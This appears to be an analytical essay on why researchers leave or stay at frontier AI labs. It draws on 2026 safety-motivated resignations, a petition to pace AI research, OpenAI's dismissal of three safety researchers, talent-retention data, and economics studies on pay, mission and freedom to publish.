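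Anthropic's founding hurt OpenAI far more, because it created the company whose model led Artificial Analysis' ranking in November 2026. But Anthropic's founders had more than one motive. Amodei has said that arguing with somebody else's vision is unproductive and that it is better to build your own with people you trust. Schulman, an OpenAI founder who left for Anthropic, said his reason was not a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI. He stayed at Anthropic for only about six months.

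In June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter about the technology's risks and the difficulty of criticising these companies. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the practice became public in May 2024, OpenAI dropped it and said it would not take anyone's shares.

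### The resignations of February 2026

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that several researchers who worked on safeguards at leading labs publicly quit within a week. The two best-known resignations that month had little to do with winning or losing the AI race.

Mrinank Sharma led a safeguards research team at Anthropic and was the first author of the 2025 study of its filters. In a resignation letter, Sharma wrote that the world was in peril from several connected crises, not only AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was, for himself and within the organisation, to let values govern actions. He planned to leave the field and perhaps study poetry.

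Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. In a New York Times essay, she argued that advertising would give the company a reason to exploit what people had told the chatbot about their health, relationships and beliefs. She objected to how OpenAI planned to make money, not to how fast it was developing AI. She also had a fellowship at Harvard, so she didn't need a job at another AI lab.

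### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. By Stanciuc's account, Coxon thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure the labs were under, though he didn't dismiss it as fake. His reason was that researchers who see the dangers keep working because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

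In a *Scoop* interview with Mills (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He also said the company sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. Zarkesh, who left Anthropic at about the same time, made a similar complaint.

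Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. That makes his stated reason more credible, since he gave up money he could have had by waiting. Mills points out that others who resigned over safety, particularly from Google, had worked at their companies for years and had presumably received their shares. Coxon still owned shares in OpenAI, but he criticised that company as well.

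His career shows that a careful lab can both attract and disappoint researchers. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, stayed four months, and then said he was leaving the industry. Anthropic lost someone who helped make its models more capable, though not to a competitor.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best. He stayed, which shows that two people at the same company can agree about the danger but disagree about whether working there reduces it.

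### David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework.

Robinson objected to OpenAI's culture more than to any missing rule. He argued that the company moves too quickly between launches to be careful enough, and he wanted frontier labs to work with the rigour of a nuclear plant. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him arguing that releasing products and then fixing problems, as OpenAI does, "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it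 keeps improving its safety measures. Simon (2026) interviewed Robinson a week later in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*. It is unclear where Robinson will work next.

His account carries some weight because he wrote the rules that he considers insufficient. It also supports the view that a lab can have a detailed safety framework and still lose staff who think the lab is careless. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) collected online comments, including a skeptical demand that anyone who quits an AI company over conscience should reveal how many shares they own and have sold. Wealth makes it easier to quit, but it doesn't show that the stated reason is false, since it may allow people to act on a concern they already had.

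### Who gains when a researcher leaves

The competitive effect of a departure depends on where the researcher goes. When Leike moved to Anthropic, his former lab lost a researcher and a rival gained one. When Coxon left the industry, Anthropic lost a researcher but no other lab gained one. A careful lab that wants to recruit its rivals' unhappy employees has to persuade them that working at a frontier lab is defensible at all.

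A safety-focused lab attracts researchers who worry about AI, so it employs more people who might quit if it falls short of their standards. The resignations of Sharma, Coxon and Zarkesh therefore don't show that Anthropic is less careful than a lab where nobody quits in protest. A lab that hired only people unconcerned about safety would have few such resignations, however reckless it was.

How much a departure hurts a lab also depends on the researcher's job. Robinson and Sharma worked on safety, so their departures probably did little to slow the next model. Losing them could still hurt later, if fewer people are left to prevent an accident that would stop training for weeks. Shazeer's departure was a more direct loss for Google, because he designed models. Coxon also worked on capabilities, which shows that some people outside safety teams want more caution too.

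### Why more people complain of too little caution

These cases establish that both motives exist. They can't show how common either is, because most researchers change jobs without publicly explaining why.

People who quit over safety have a strong reason to speak, since publicity may warn the public or put pressure on their former employer. Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day. Researchers who leave because they find safety reviews tedious have little to gain from saying so. They could look careless, annoy former colleagues and embarrass a new employer that wants a reputation for safety. They are more likely to talk about an exciting opportunity, so Shazeer's polite announcement doesn't rule out frustration with Google's reviews.

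The public record could be misleading about why researchers leave. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 60 researchers leave because they feel restricted and 20 leave because their lab is careless. If one in 30 of the first group and half of the second explain themselves in public, the public hears from 2 people who felt restricted and 10 who wanted more caution. Feeling restricted would then look one-fifth as common as wanting more caution, when it was actually three times as common.

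People who leave over safety also have reasons to keep quiet. They may own shares in the company, have signed an agreement not to criticise it, or hope to work with former colleagues again. The public record probably still exaggerates their numbers, but their silence makes it uncertain by how much. The record also misses people who never apply to a lab because they consider it too restrictive or too dangerous.

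### The petition to pace the frontier

Most researchers who want more caution haven't quit. In February 2026, more than 200 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on military use of AI, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Those limits had put Anthropic, a competitor of their employers, at a disadvantage. The letter is hard to reconcile with the idea that researchers generally resent such limits, though the signers are a small share of two large workforces.

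"Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 petition for tools to slow AI development, was much larger. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July, the day it appeared, according to akrolsmir's copy, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison later gave a total of 1,324. Nearly a quarter of the first-day signers (267 people) were anonymous. Some may have feared consequences at work, and others may just have wanted to avoid attention.

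Thezvi's commentary in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* includes the share of employees at three companies who signed the letter, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn.

| Company | Share of employees who signed | Signatures | Employees (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | 10,200 |

The share of staff who signed was three times as high at Anthropic as at OpenAI, which fits the idea that people who worry about AI gather at the safety-focused lab. But signing was also easy at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders had signed. The staff numbers are rough and include people in sales and administration.

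Some of the OpenAI signers work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and robotics rather than safety. These are the researchers a careful lab would lose if step 4 of the argument were right. One OpenAI employee, Geoff Penington, commented that he used to wish it were easier to find big improvements in training and now partly wished it were harder.

However, signing required little of them. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signers did not ask any company to slow down at the time. Peter Wildeford, who works on AI policy and had talked to many of the signers, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. The signers also disagreed about what pacing should involve. In comments collected in The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google said deliberate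 pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a plan to a panicked response. Schulman wanted the labs to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its language, Axios reported. The signers also accepted the companies' main excuse for not slowing down by describing every company as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". The petition is therefore better evidence that researchers would accept a common rule than that they would stay at a lab that held back alone.

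### What scarce researchers can demand

The best researchers are hard to replace, which gives them influence over their employers. In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an unnamed OpenAI investor says that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep top research talent. This is the opposite of step 4. It is only one person's opinion, but an investor has a financial reason to care about what keeps researchers at the company.

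Curi also reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that favours AI development, after some researchers openly criticised the group. Employees say they helped move the company from resisting regulation to working with state lawmakers. OpenAI recently supported a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California.

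It is unclear how much of this the researchers caused. A spokesperson said OpenAI's positions depend on what the company sees in its technology and how fast it is advancing. Sources close to several companies told Curi that executives had also responded to public hostility and the attention safety incidents attracted. Once regulation seems inevitable, a company has a reason to support a bill it can influence.

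The changes also mostly concern rules that would apply to both OpenAI and its competitors. Supporting an audit law pleases worried employees without putting the company behind its rivals, so it is an easier concession than delaying a model. Researchers may have less influence over precautions that would make their employer lose its lead.

Researchers' influence can also hurt a company. One source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach an agreement with the Pentagon, which suggests that employees can make it harder for a company to drop a precaution at a large customer's demand.

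### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information. They were the safety researchers Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had recently posted about the risks of AI, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). On 11 September, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

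OpenAI and the three safety researchers it fired disagree about the reason. In ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him for how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says talking to METR was part of his job. Balesni, who worked with other companies so that models' reasoning can still be monitored, believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety before the company's short-term interests.

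Wang gave a different explanation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI told her she was fired over her access to an executive's email. Wang said the company had given her this access for recruiting and had not acted on her request to remove it. She also said she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

In an open letter on 8 October, the three denied leaking information to the press and warned that the dismissals had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found clear violations of its policies, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokesperson described a pattern of misconduct that went beyond sharing information with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader praised the three researchers' work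 and agreed with their requests for embedded outside auditors and models that people can monitor. Bot Mutiny knew of no outside review of either account.

If safety researchers now expect to lose their jobs for working closely with evaluators, OpenAI will find it harder to keep them. Its precautions could also weaken, since outside testing depends on employees willing to explain what went wrong. But a more careful lab also has to protect its secrets. Anthropic tries to prevent the theft of its models' weights partly for safety reasons, and an employee who ignored its security rules could make its models more dangerous.

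Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, said in comments quoted by 爱范儿 that he didn't think safety researchers should have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but he wanted to know what kind of information could justify such a damaging step. OpenAI has not said what the information was, so outsiders can't tell whether it enforced an ordinary confidentiality rule or punished people for pressing it to be more careful.

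## Pay, mission and freedom: data on where researchers choose to work

According to the available figures, researchers don't generally leave careful labs for less careful ones. Anthropic keeps more of its staff than OpenAI does, and in the year to August 2026 it hired more of the researchers leaving Google DeepMind than any other company did. But Anthropic also reportedly pays the most and its shares have risen sharply, so these figures don't show that its caution attracted researchers.

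### Counting who stays and who leaves

The most widely quoted figures come from a May report by SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. The report compared retention rates, meaning the share of employees still at a company after two years. The rate was 80 percent at Anthropic, 78 percent at Google DeepMind, 67 percent at OpenAI and 64 percent at Meta.

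For these rates, SignalFire counted people hired at least two years earlier, so they had joined by about the spring of 2023, when Anthropic was a small company releasing its first chatbot. Fortune (2025) mistakenly described the rates as covering employees hired over the previous two years. The figures also predate Meta's huge offers of summer 2025. SignalFire's new report in June 2026 did not update the retention rates (SignalFire, 2026).

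Anthropic's lead over DeepMind is too small to mean much. If SignalFire's Anthropic group had 200 people, two percentage points would be four people. Contracts that stop staff from joining a competitor can also raise a retention rate without making staff any happier, and Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals used strict ones. California doesn't enforce such contracts, but British courts sometimes do, and DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Meta's 64 percent covers the whole company, including its sales staff, because LinkedIn doesn't list Meta's AI division separately. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new.

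SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1. SignalFire doesn't say whether it adjusted these ratios for company size. If one lab has 3,000 engineers, another has 1,000, and each loses 1 percent of them to the other, the flows are 30 and 10, a ratio of 3 to 1, even though engineers at both labs are equally likely to switch. Size could explain part of Anthropic's advantage, though probably not all of it.

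More recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British company that analyses where technical staff work. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zeki used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies. Zeki excluded managers, executives, interns and non-technical staff, so its figures are closer to the group that matters for step 4 of the argument. The next table adds SignalFire's 2025 figures for the number of people hired for each one who left, as summarised by the newsletter OODA Loop.

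| Company | Two-year retention (SignalFire) | Hires per leaver (SignalFire, 2025) | Hires per leaver (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.68 | 22 (2025) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.18 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.07 | 3 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.17 (Google) | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |

Both companies rank the labs in the same order by the number of people hired for each person who leaves, but their figures for Anthropic differ by a factor of eight. The figures cover different jobs and periods, and people often update their online profiles late, so neither number is precise.

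The ratio of hires to leavers also depends heavily on growth. A lab with 100 researchers that loses ten in a year and doubles in size has hired 110 people, or 11 per leaver. If it loses ten but grows by only 10%, it has hired 20, or two per leaver. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about two in the third quarter of 2026. Slower growth could account for much of that fall, even if its researchers were no more likely to leave.

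It is possible to correct roughly for growth. If a lab hires R people per leaver and grows by g percent in a year, it loses g/(R − 1) people for every 100 it had at the start. Zeki estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by about 152 percent a year and OpenAI's by 97 percent. If they also grew at those rates in 2025, Anthropic lost about 7 people per 100 and OpenAI about 21. SignalFire's retention rates fit this fairly well, since they correspond to losing about 11 percent of staff a year at Anthropic and 18 percent at OpenAI. (SignalFire's own ratio of 2.68 doesn't fit. At the same growth rate, it would mean that Anthropic lost 90 people per 100.)

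Anthropic probably keeps its staff better than OpenAI, and growth is not the only reason. Growth also helps retention because at a lab that more than doubles every year, most employees are in their first year and would give up shares by leaving.

Both sources have commercial interests. SignalFire invests in startups and uses its report to advertise its data, so it benefits if people believe that startups can keep staff better than large companies. It lists no frontier lab among its investments. Zeki sells its analysis of the talent market, and a story about a famous lab in decline attracts attention.

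### Where DeepMind's researchers went

Anthropic was the most common destination for researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026. It hired 25 percent of them, while Meta hired 21 percent and OpenAI 14 percent. A fair test of preferences would compare these shares with the number of jobs each company had to fill, since researchers can only move to a lab that is hiring.

Five current and former DeepMind employees gave Nolan several reasons for the departures, including:

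- cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft
- frustration over Google's position in the AI race
- low morale
- the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they went public.

The list includes neither too much caution nor too little. Nolan also describes researchers who joined to do open-ended science but ended up working on products. One former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab, "and suddenly they were asked to build products for Google."

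Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, points out that DeepMind's losses coincided with its tighter rules on publication. They also coincided with the move towards products, so the timing fits either explanation. A wish to publish can't easily explain why people chose Anthropic or OpenAI, which keep many of their methods secret. It could explain why some researchers started companies or went to Mistral, which releases the weights of many of its models. Mistral and Anthropic gained most as DeepMind's share of hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 percent in 2022–23 to 18.6 percent in 2025–26.

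DeepMind's experience suggests that a lab could lose researchers indirectly by being cautious. If precautions made its models fall behind, ambitious researchers might leave to work on the best models, even if they had no objection to the precautions. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Google's models trailed the leading American models in intelligence and coding tests. Google had also missed two target dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro, though there is no evidence that caution caused the delay.

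Zeki compiled its data in August 2026, before OpenAI shelved a finished model and Anthropic delayed its next one, so the data can't show whether researchers stay at a lab that withholds or delays models. The data does cover the six months after Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause, and that change evidently didn't stop DeepMind's researchers from joining Anthropic.

### Meta's offers of 2025

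In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to regain its place among the leading AI labs by hiring researchers from its competitors. It offered people at OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies up to hundreds of millions of dollars to join its new Superintelligence Labs, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

Many researchers accepted Meta's offers. The Verge's *Meta is trying to win the AI race with money* reported that as many as ten of OpenAI's top researchers and model developers had joined, while others Meta approached had refused. An internal memo from Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, which CNBC published at the end of June 2025, listed 11 recruits, including seven from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one from Anthropic. This fits the idea that Anthropic's staff were harder to recruit. But OpenAI had more researchers, Meta has not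 disclosed how many offers it made at each company, and 11 people are too few to prove much.

That August, Fortune reported that Amodei was proud that Anthropic's employees had turned down offers of $100 million. He said Meta was trying to buy "something that cannot be bought", alignment with the mission. The refusals suggest that pay wasn't their only consideration, but employees who stayed also kept shares in a company whose value was rising fast. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and the stock market valued it at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading in November 2026. A stake worth $5 million at the first valuation would have been worth about $140 million at the second, or somewhat less after allowing for new shares. Nobody could have counted on this in 2025, but an employee who expected even part of that gain had a financial reason to refuse Meta.

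Wired reported in August 2025 that two of Meta's recruits, Avi Verma and Ethan Knight, had returned to OpenAI after less than a month. A year later, Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that several of the prized recruits had left, some for OpenAI. Other recruits took senior jobs at Meta, such as Shengjia Zhao, who came from OpenAI and became the new lab's chief scientist. Without a count of everyone who accepted and how long they stayed, it's unclear whether people hired with huge offers leave sooner than others. Meta's offers still attracted researchers, and the company hired a fifth of the people who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026.

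A strong safety mission doesn't always keep people from accepting such offers. The startup Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025.

### The departure of xAI's founders

xAI is the frontier lab that critics most often describe as careless, so its record would be a useful comparison with Anthropic's. But SignalFire left it out, and the Zeki figures that Nolan reports don't include it, which leaves only its founders.

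Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with 11 others, and TechCrunch reported in February 2026 that half of the 12 had left. Their reasons varied. Kyle Kosic returned to OpenAI in 2024. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm that would back AI safety research, among other things. Greg Yang stepped back in January 2026 because of Lyme disease. The Chinese outlet 新智元 reported in *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026) that Ross Nordeen later joined Anthropic.

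Losing so many founders in three years is evidence that taking fewer precautions doesn't by itself keep people, but it doesn't show that carelessness drove them away. Thinking Machines, a startup founded by former OpenAI staff, lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to Axios. Founders of AI companies have many other choices, and may leave because of exhaustion, quarrels or a better idea.

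### Rival explanations for Anthropic's success

The evidence that people join Anthropic for its mission comes largely from Anthropic. At a 2024 conference, Amodei said he has recruits give the companies they turned down a written list of their reasons (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned*). These lists would be strong evidence if the companies published them, especially if they also covered pay.

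Anthropic advertises its mission and also screens candidates for commitment to it. Mills reported in August 2026 that every candidate has a culture interview. One candidate recalled being asked how they would react if Anthropic gave up on AI because of the dangers and its shares became worthless. The interview probably screens out some people who would dislike precautions, so Anthropic's high retention may partly reflect whom it hires rather than how people in general react to precautions.

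But candidates can guess the preferred answer. Mills notes that some pay thousands of dollars for coaching. 新智元 repeats an online story about an applicant who deleted posts supporting open source, practised arguing that it was a security risk and got a job paying $1 million. The story is hearsay, but it illustrates why interviewers can't reliably tell whether candidates believe their answers or have just rehearsed them.

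SignalFire attributed Anthropic's advantage to autonomy, flexible work, a lack of office politics and the popularity of Claude among developers, and didn't mention safety. These explanations are also guesses, because LinkedIn profiles don't record why people move.

According to Fore, Anthropic's 5,300 employees held shares worth an average of more than $40 million each at its public offering price. A few hundred very large stakes raise that average, and someone who joined in the autumn of 2026 may own little. Still, a researcher choosing a lab in 2025 could reasonably have hoped to get rich from shares at Anthropic or OpenAI, while DeepMind's staff received shares in Google, which was already public and less likely to multiply in value.

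Anthropic's ordinary pay is high too. 新智元 gives the typical package for a senior software engineer as about $562,000 a year. The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI’s biggest salaries* cites the engineer Gergely Orosz as saying that Anthropic reportedly pays more than any other lab, including OpenAI. If researchers valued the mission highly, Anthropic should be able to hire them for less than its rivals pay. Perhaps it could, and pays more to get even better people, but its high pay makes it hard to tell how much the mission attracts researchers.

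Other pay policies fit the mission explanation better. Anthropic doesn't negotiate its job offers, according to Mills, and Amodei has said it won't match rivals' offers to its staff because that would be unfair to equally good colleagues. Such a policy can work if employees care about something other than salary, or if they expect the shares they already have to be worth more than a rival's offer.

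It will soon be easier to test whether researchers stay at Anthropic for the expected value of their shares. Fore cites an estimate that at least 598 employees, not counting the founders, had stakes worth more than $100 million. Once they can sell their shares freely, they will have much less financial reason to stay. An industry source told The Verge in 2025 that a few hundred top researchers were already "post-money", meaning that they could retire and would work only for a company whose vision or leadership they believed in. If Anthropic's wealthiest researchers stay for years after they can sell, that will be much better evidence that the mission keeps them there than anything from before the offering.

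**Computing power and freedom.** According to Axios, top researchers say they care a great deal about computing power, a say in what their lab builds, and the chance to follow their own technical ideas. A lack of computing power can't be the main reason researchers leave DeepMind, because Google has more of it than almost anyone. How much of it researchers can use for their own ideas may matter more. A safety-focused lab could be at a disadvantage if monitoring and safety research take up a large share of its computing power, but it could have an advantage with researchers who want to work on safety.

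Freedom to speak also attracts researchers. Curi writes that their bargaining power has won them perks such as policies that let them praise, criticise and speculate about AI on social media. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers could make its policy less attractive.

**Model quality.** Researchers generally want to work on the best models, and by late 2026 Anthropic had the highest-ranked one. Model quality can't fully explain the flows SignalFire measured, which mostly happened in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI had the better-known product and far more users. It is a more convincing explanation for the DeepMind departures of 2026, since the staff mentioned Google's position in the race.

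Researchers follow colleagues they admire. Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, who had worked on AlphaFold with John Jumper, soon followed him to Anthropic. By August 2026, 13 of the main AlphaFold2 paper's 29 authors had left DeepMind. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that one or two key hires can attract more, and that a major departure can lead to others.

This makes the other explanations harder to separate. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI as a group, partly over safety, and attracted researchers who shared their concerns. Those researchers helped build strong models, which made the company valuable, and its value attracted people who cared about neither safety nor the founders. So the mission could have been essential to Anthropic's early recruiting even if few people join for it today. The 2025 retention figures cover early recruits, so they may be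 a poor guide to how the much larger company of 2026 would cope with a long delay.

Amodei seems to have noticed the change. On 3 August 2026, Axios reported, citing one unnamed source, that he had expressed concern about new talent coming for the money instead of the mission. Later accounts made this sound more certain. Six days later, for example, 新智元 presented it as a warning Amodei had given inside the company and added a quotation that isn't in the Axios report. Two former employees told Mills that the interview question about the mission and the share price was a later addition, but online posts show that candidates were getting it by 2025, which suggests the concern is older than the Axios report.

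### What scientists give up for the freedom to publish

Studies outside AI can separate motives that occur together at Anthropic. The best known, the economist Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), concerns publication. Stern asked biologists finishing postdoctoral positions about their job offers, including the salary and whether the employer would let them publish.

Stern compared job offers made to the same scientist, because the best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, which makes comparisons between different people misleading. Firms that let scientists publish offered roughly a quarter less than firms that didn't. A biologist offered $100,000 by a firm that didn't allow publication might be offered about $75,000 by one that did.

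If the same held in AI, a lab that restricted publication for safety reasons would have to pay about a third more to stay equally attractive to researchers. For 1,000 researchers who would otherwise earn $500,000 each, that would cost about $167 million a year. Anthropic would take in that much revenue in less than a day at its rate from the third quarter of 2026.

The result may not transfer well, because AI researchers' shares can matter far more to them than their salaries. Published papers also help a scientist get the next job, so scientists may accept part of the pay cut to advance their careers rather than to gain freedom. *Not All Scientists Pay to Be Scientists* (Sauermann and Roach, 2014) surveyed doctoral students in science and engineering and found that many would give up little or no pay to publish. A lab with strict rules could recruit those people without paying extra.

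### Social purpose as a recruiting tool

*Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hedblom, Hickman and List, 2019) describes an experiment involving more than 1,100 job seekers that tested how an employer's social purpose affects recruiting. The researchers set up a real firm, advertised data-entry work, and randomly varied both the wage and whether they described the work as socially oriented.

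The social message increased the number of applicants by 25 percent, about as much as a 36 percent rise in wages would have. It also attracted people who worked faster and made fewer mistakes. Because people were randomly assigned to see the message, the difference can't come from the firm's reputation, growth or share price, which confound comparisons between AI labs.

Purpose and pay also reinforced each other, so the message worked better alongside a higher wage. If AI researchers respond the same way, Anthropic's mission and pay could each make the other more effective in recruiting them, so it may be a mistake to ask whether researchers join for one or the other.

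However, the data-entry workers took a short job with a firm they had never heard of, while a leading AI researcher can choose between several famous labs. The firm's social purpose also put no limits on the workers, whereas a safety-focused lab asks researchers to accept delays and restrictions. The experiment supports the claim that a reputation for responsibility attracts applicants, but it doesn't show that they would accept a six-month pause.

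### Limits on stem cell research

American stem cell policy is a closer parallel to a restriction that scientists dislike. In August 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to existing cell lines. Scientists could still use private money, and other countries, including Britain, had looser rules. Roger Pedersen, a prominent stem cell researcher, moved from San Francisco to Cambridge that year, and many people expected others to follow.

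*Research policy and the mobility of US stem cell scientists* (Levine, 2006) found that stem cell researchers were more likely than scientists in less controversial biomedical fields to receive job offers from abroad. This suggests that foreign employers saw an opportunity. But not everyone who receives an offer moves, and a new and fashionable field might have attracted more offers even without the restrictions on stem cell research.

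In *Growing Stem Cells*, Furman, Murray and Stern (2012) measured the policy's effect on research itself by comparing American and foreign publications before and after it. They used other fields to estimate what would have happened without the policy. American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35 to 40 percent below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, led by researchers at elite American institutions and those who worked with foreign partners.

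The stem cell restriction slowed the work considerably at first, but many of the scientists seem to have found ways around it without emigrating. Their recovery suggests that a partial restriction may not slow a field for long. AI researchers can change employers more easily, often without leaving San Francisco, so a limit at one lab could drive away more people than the national restriction did. But many of the stem cell scientists disagreed with the government that restricted them, while researchers at a safety-focused lab often joined knowing that it would impose limits.

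### What AI researchers think of limits

Surveys of AI researchers mostly ask about their opinions, not their choice of employer. One of the most relevant, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, surveyed 524 people who had published at leading machine learning conferences. A strong majority thought that the field should prioritize safety research and that institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it. Respondents had moderate trust in most Western technology companies to develop AI in the public interest, but low trust in Facebook, now Meta.

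These answers make it unlikely that most researchers object to precautions in principle. But the researchers answered in 2019, before ChatGPT and before anyone was offering researchers $100 million, and they gave up nothing by supporting a review in a questionnaire. A better survey would ask researchers to choose between pairs of hypothetical job offers that differ in pay, computing power, publication rules and the chance of a long pause. Their choices could be used to estimate how much extra a careful lab would have to pay, or how much less it could pay.
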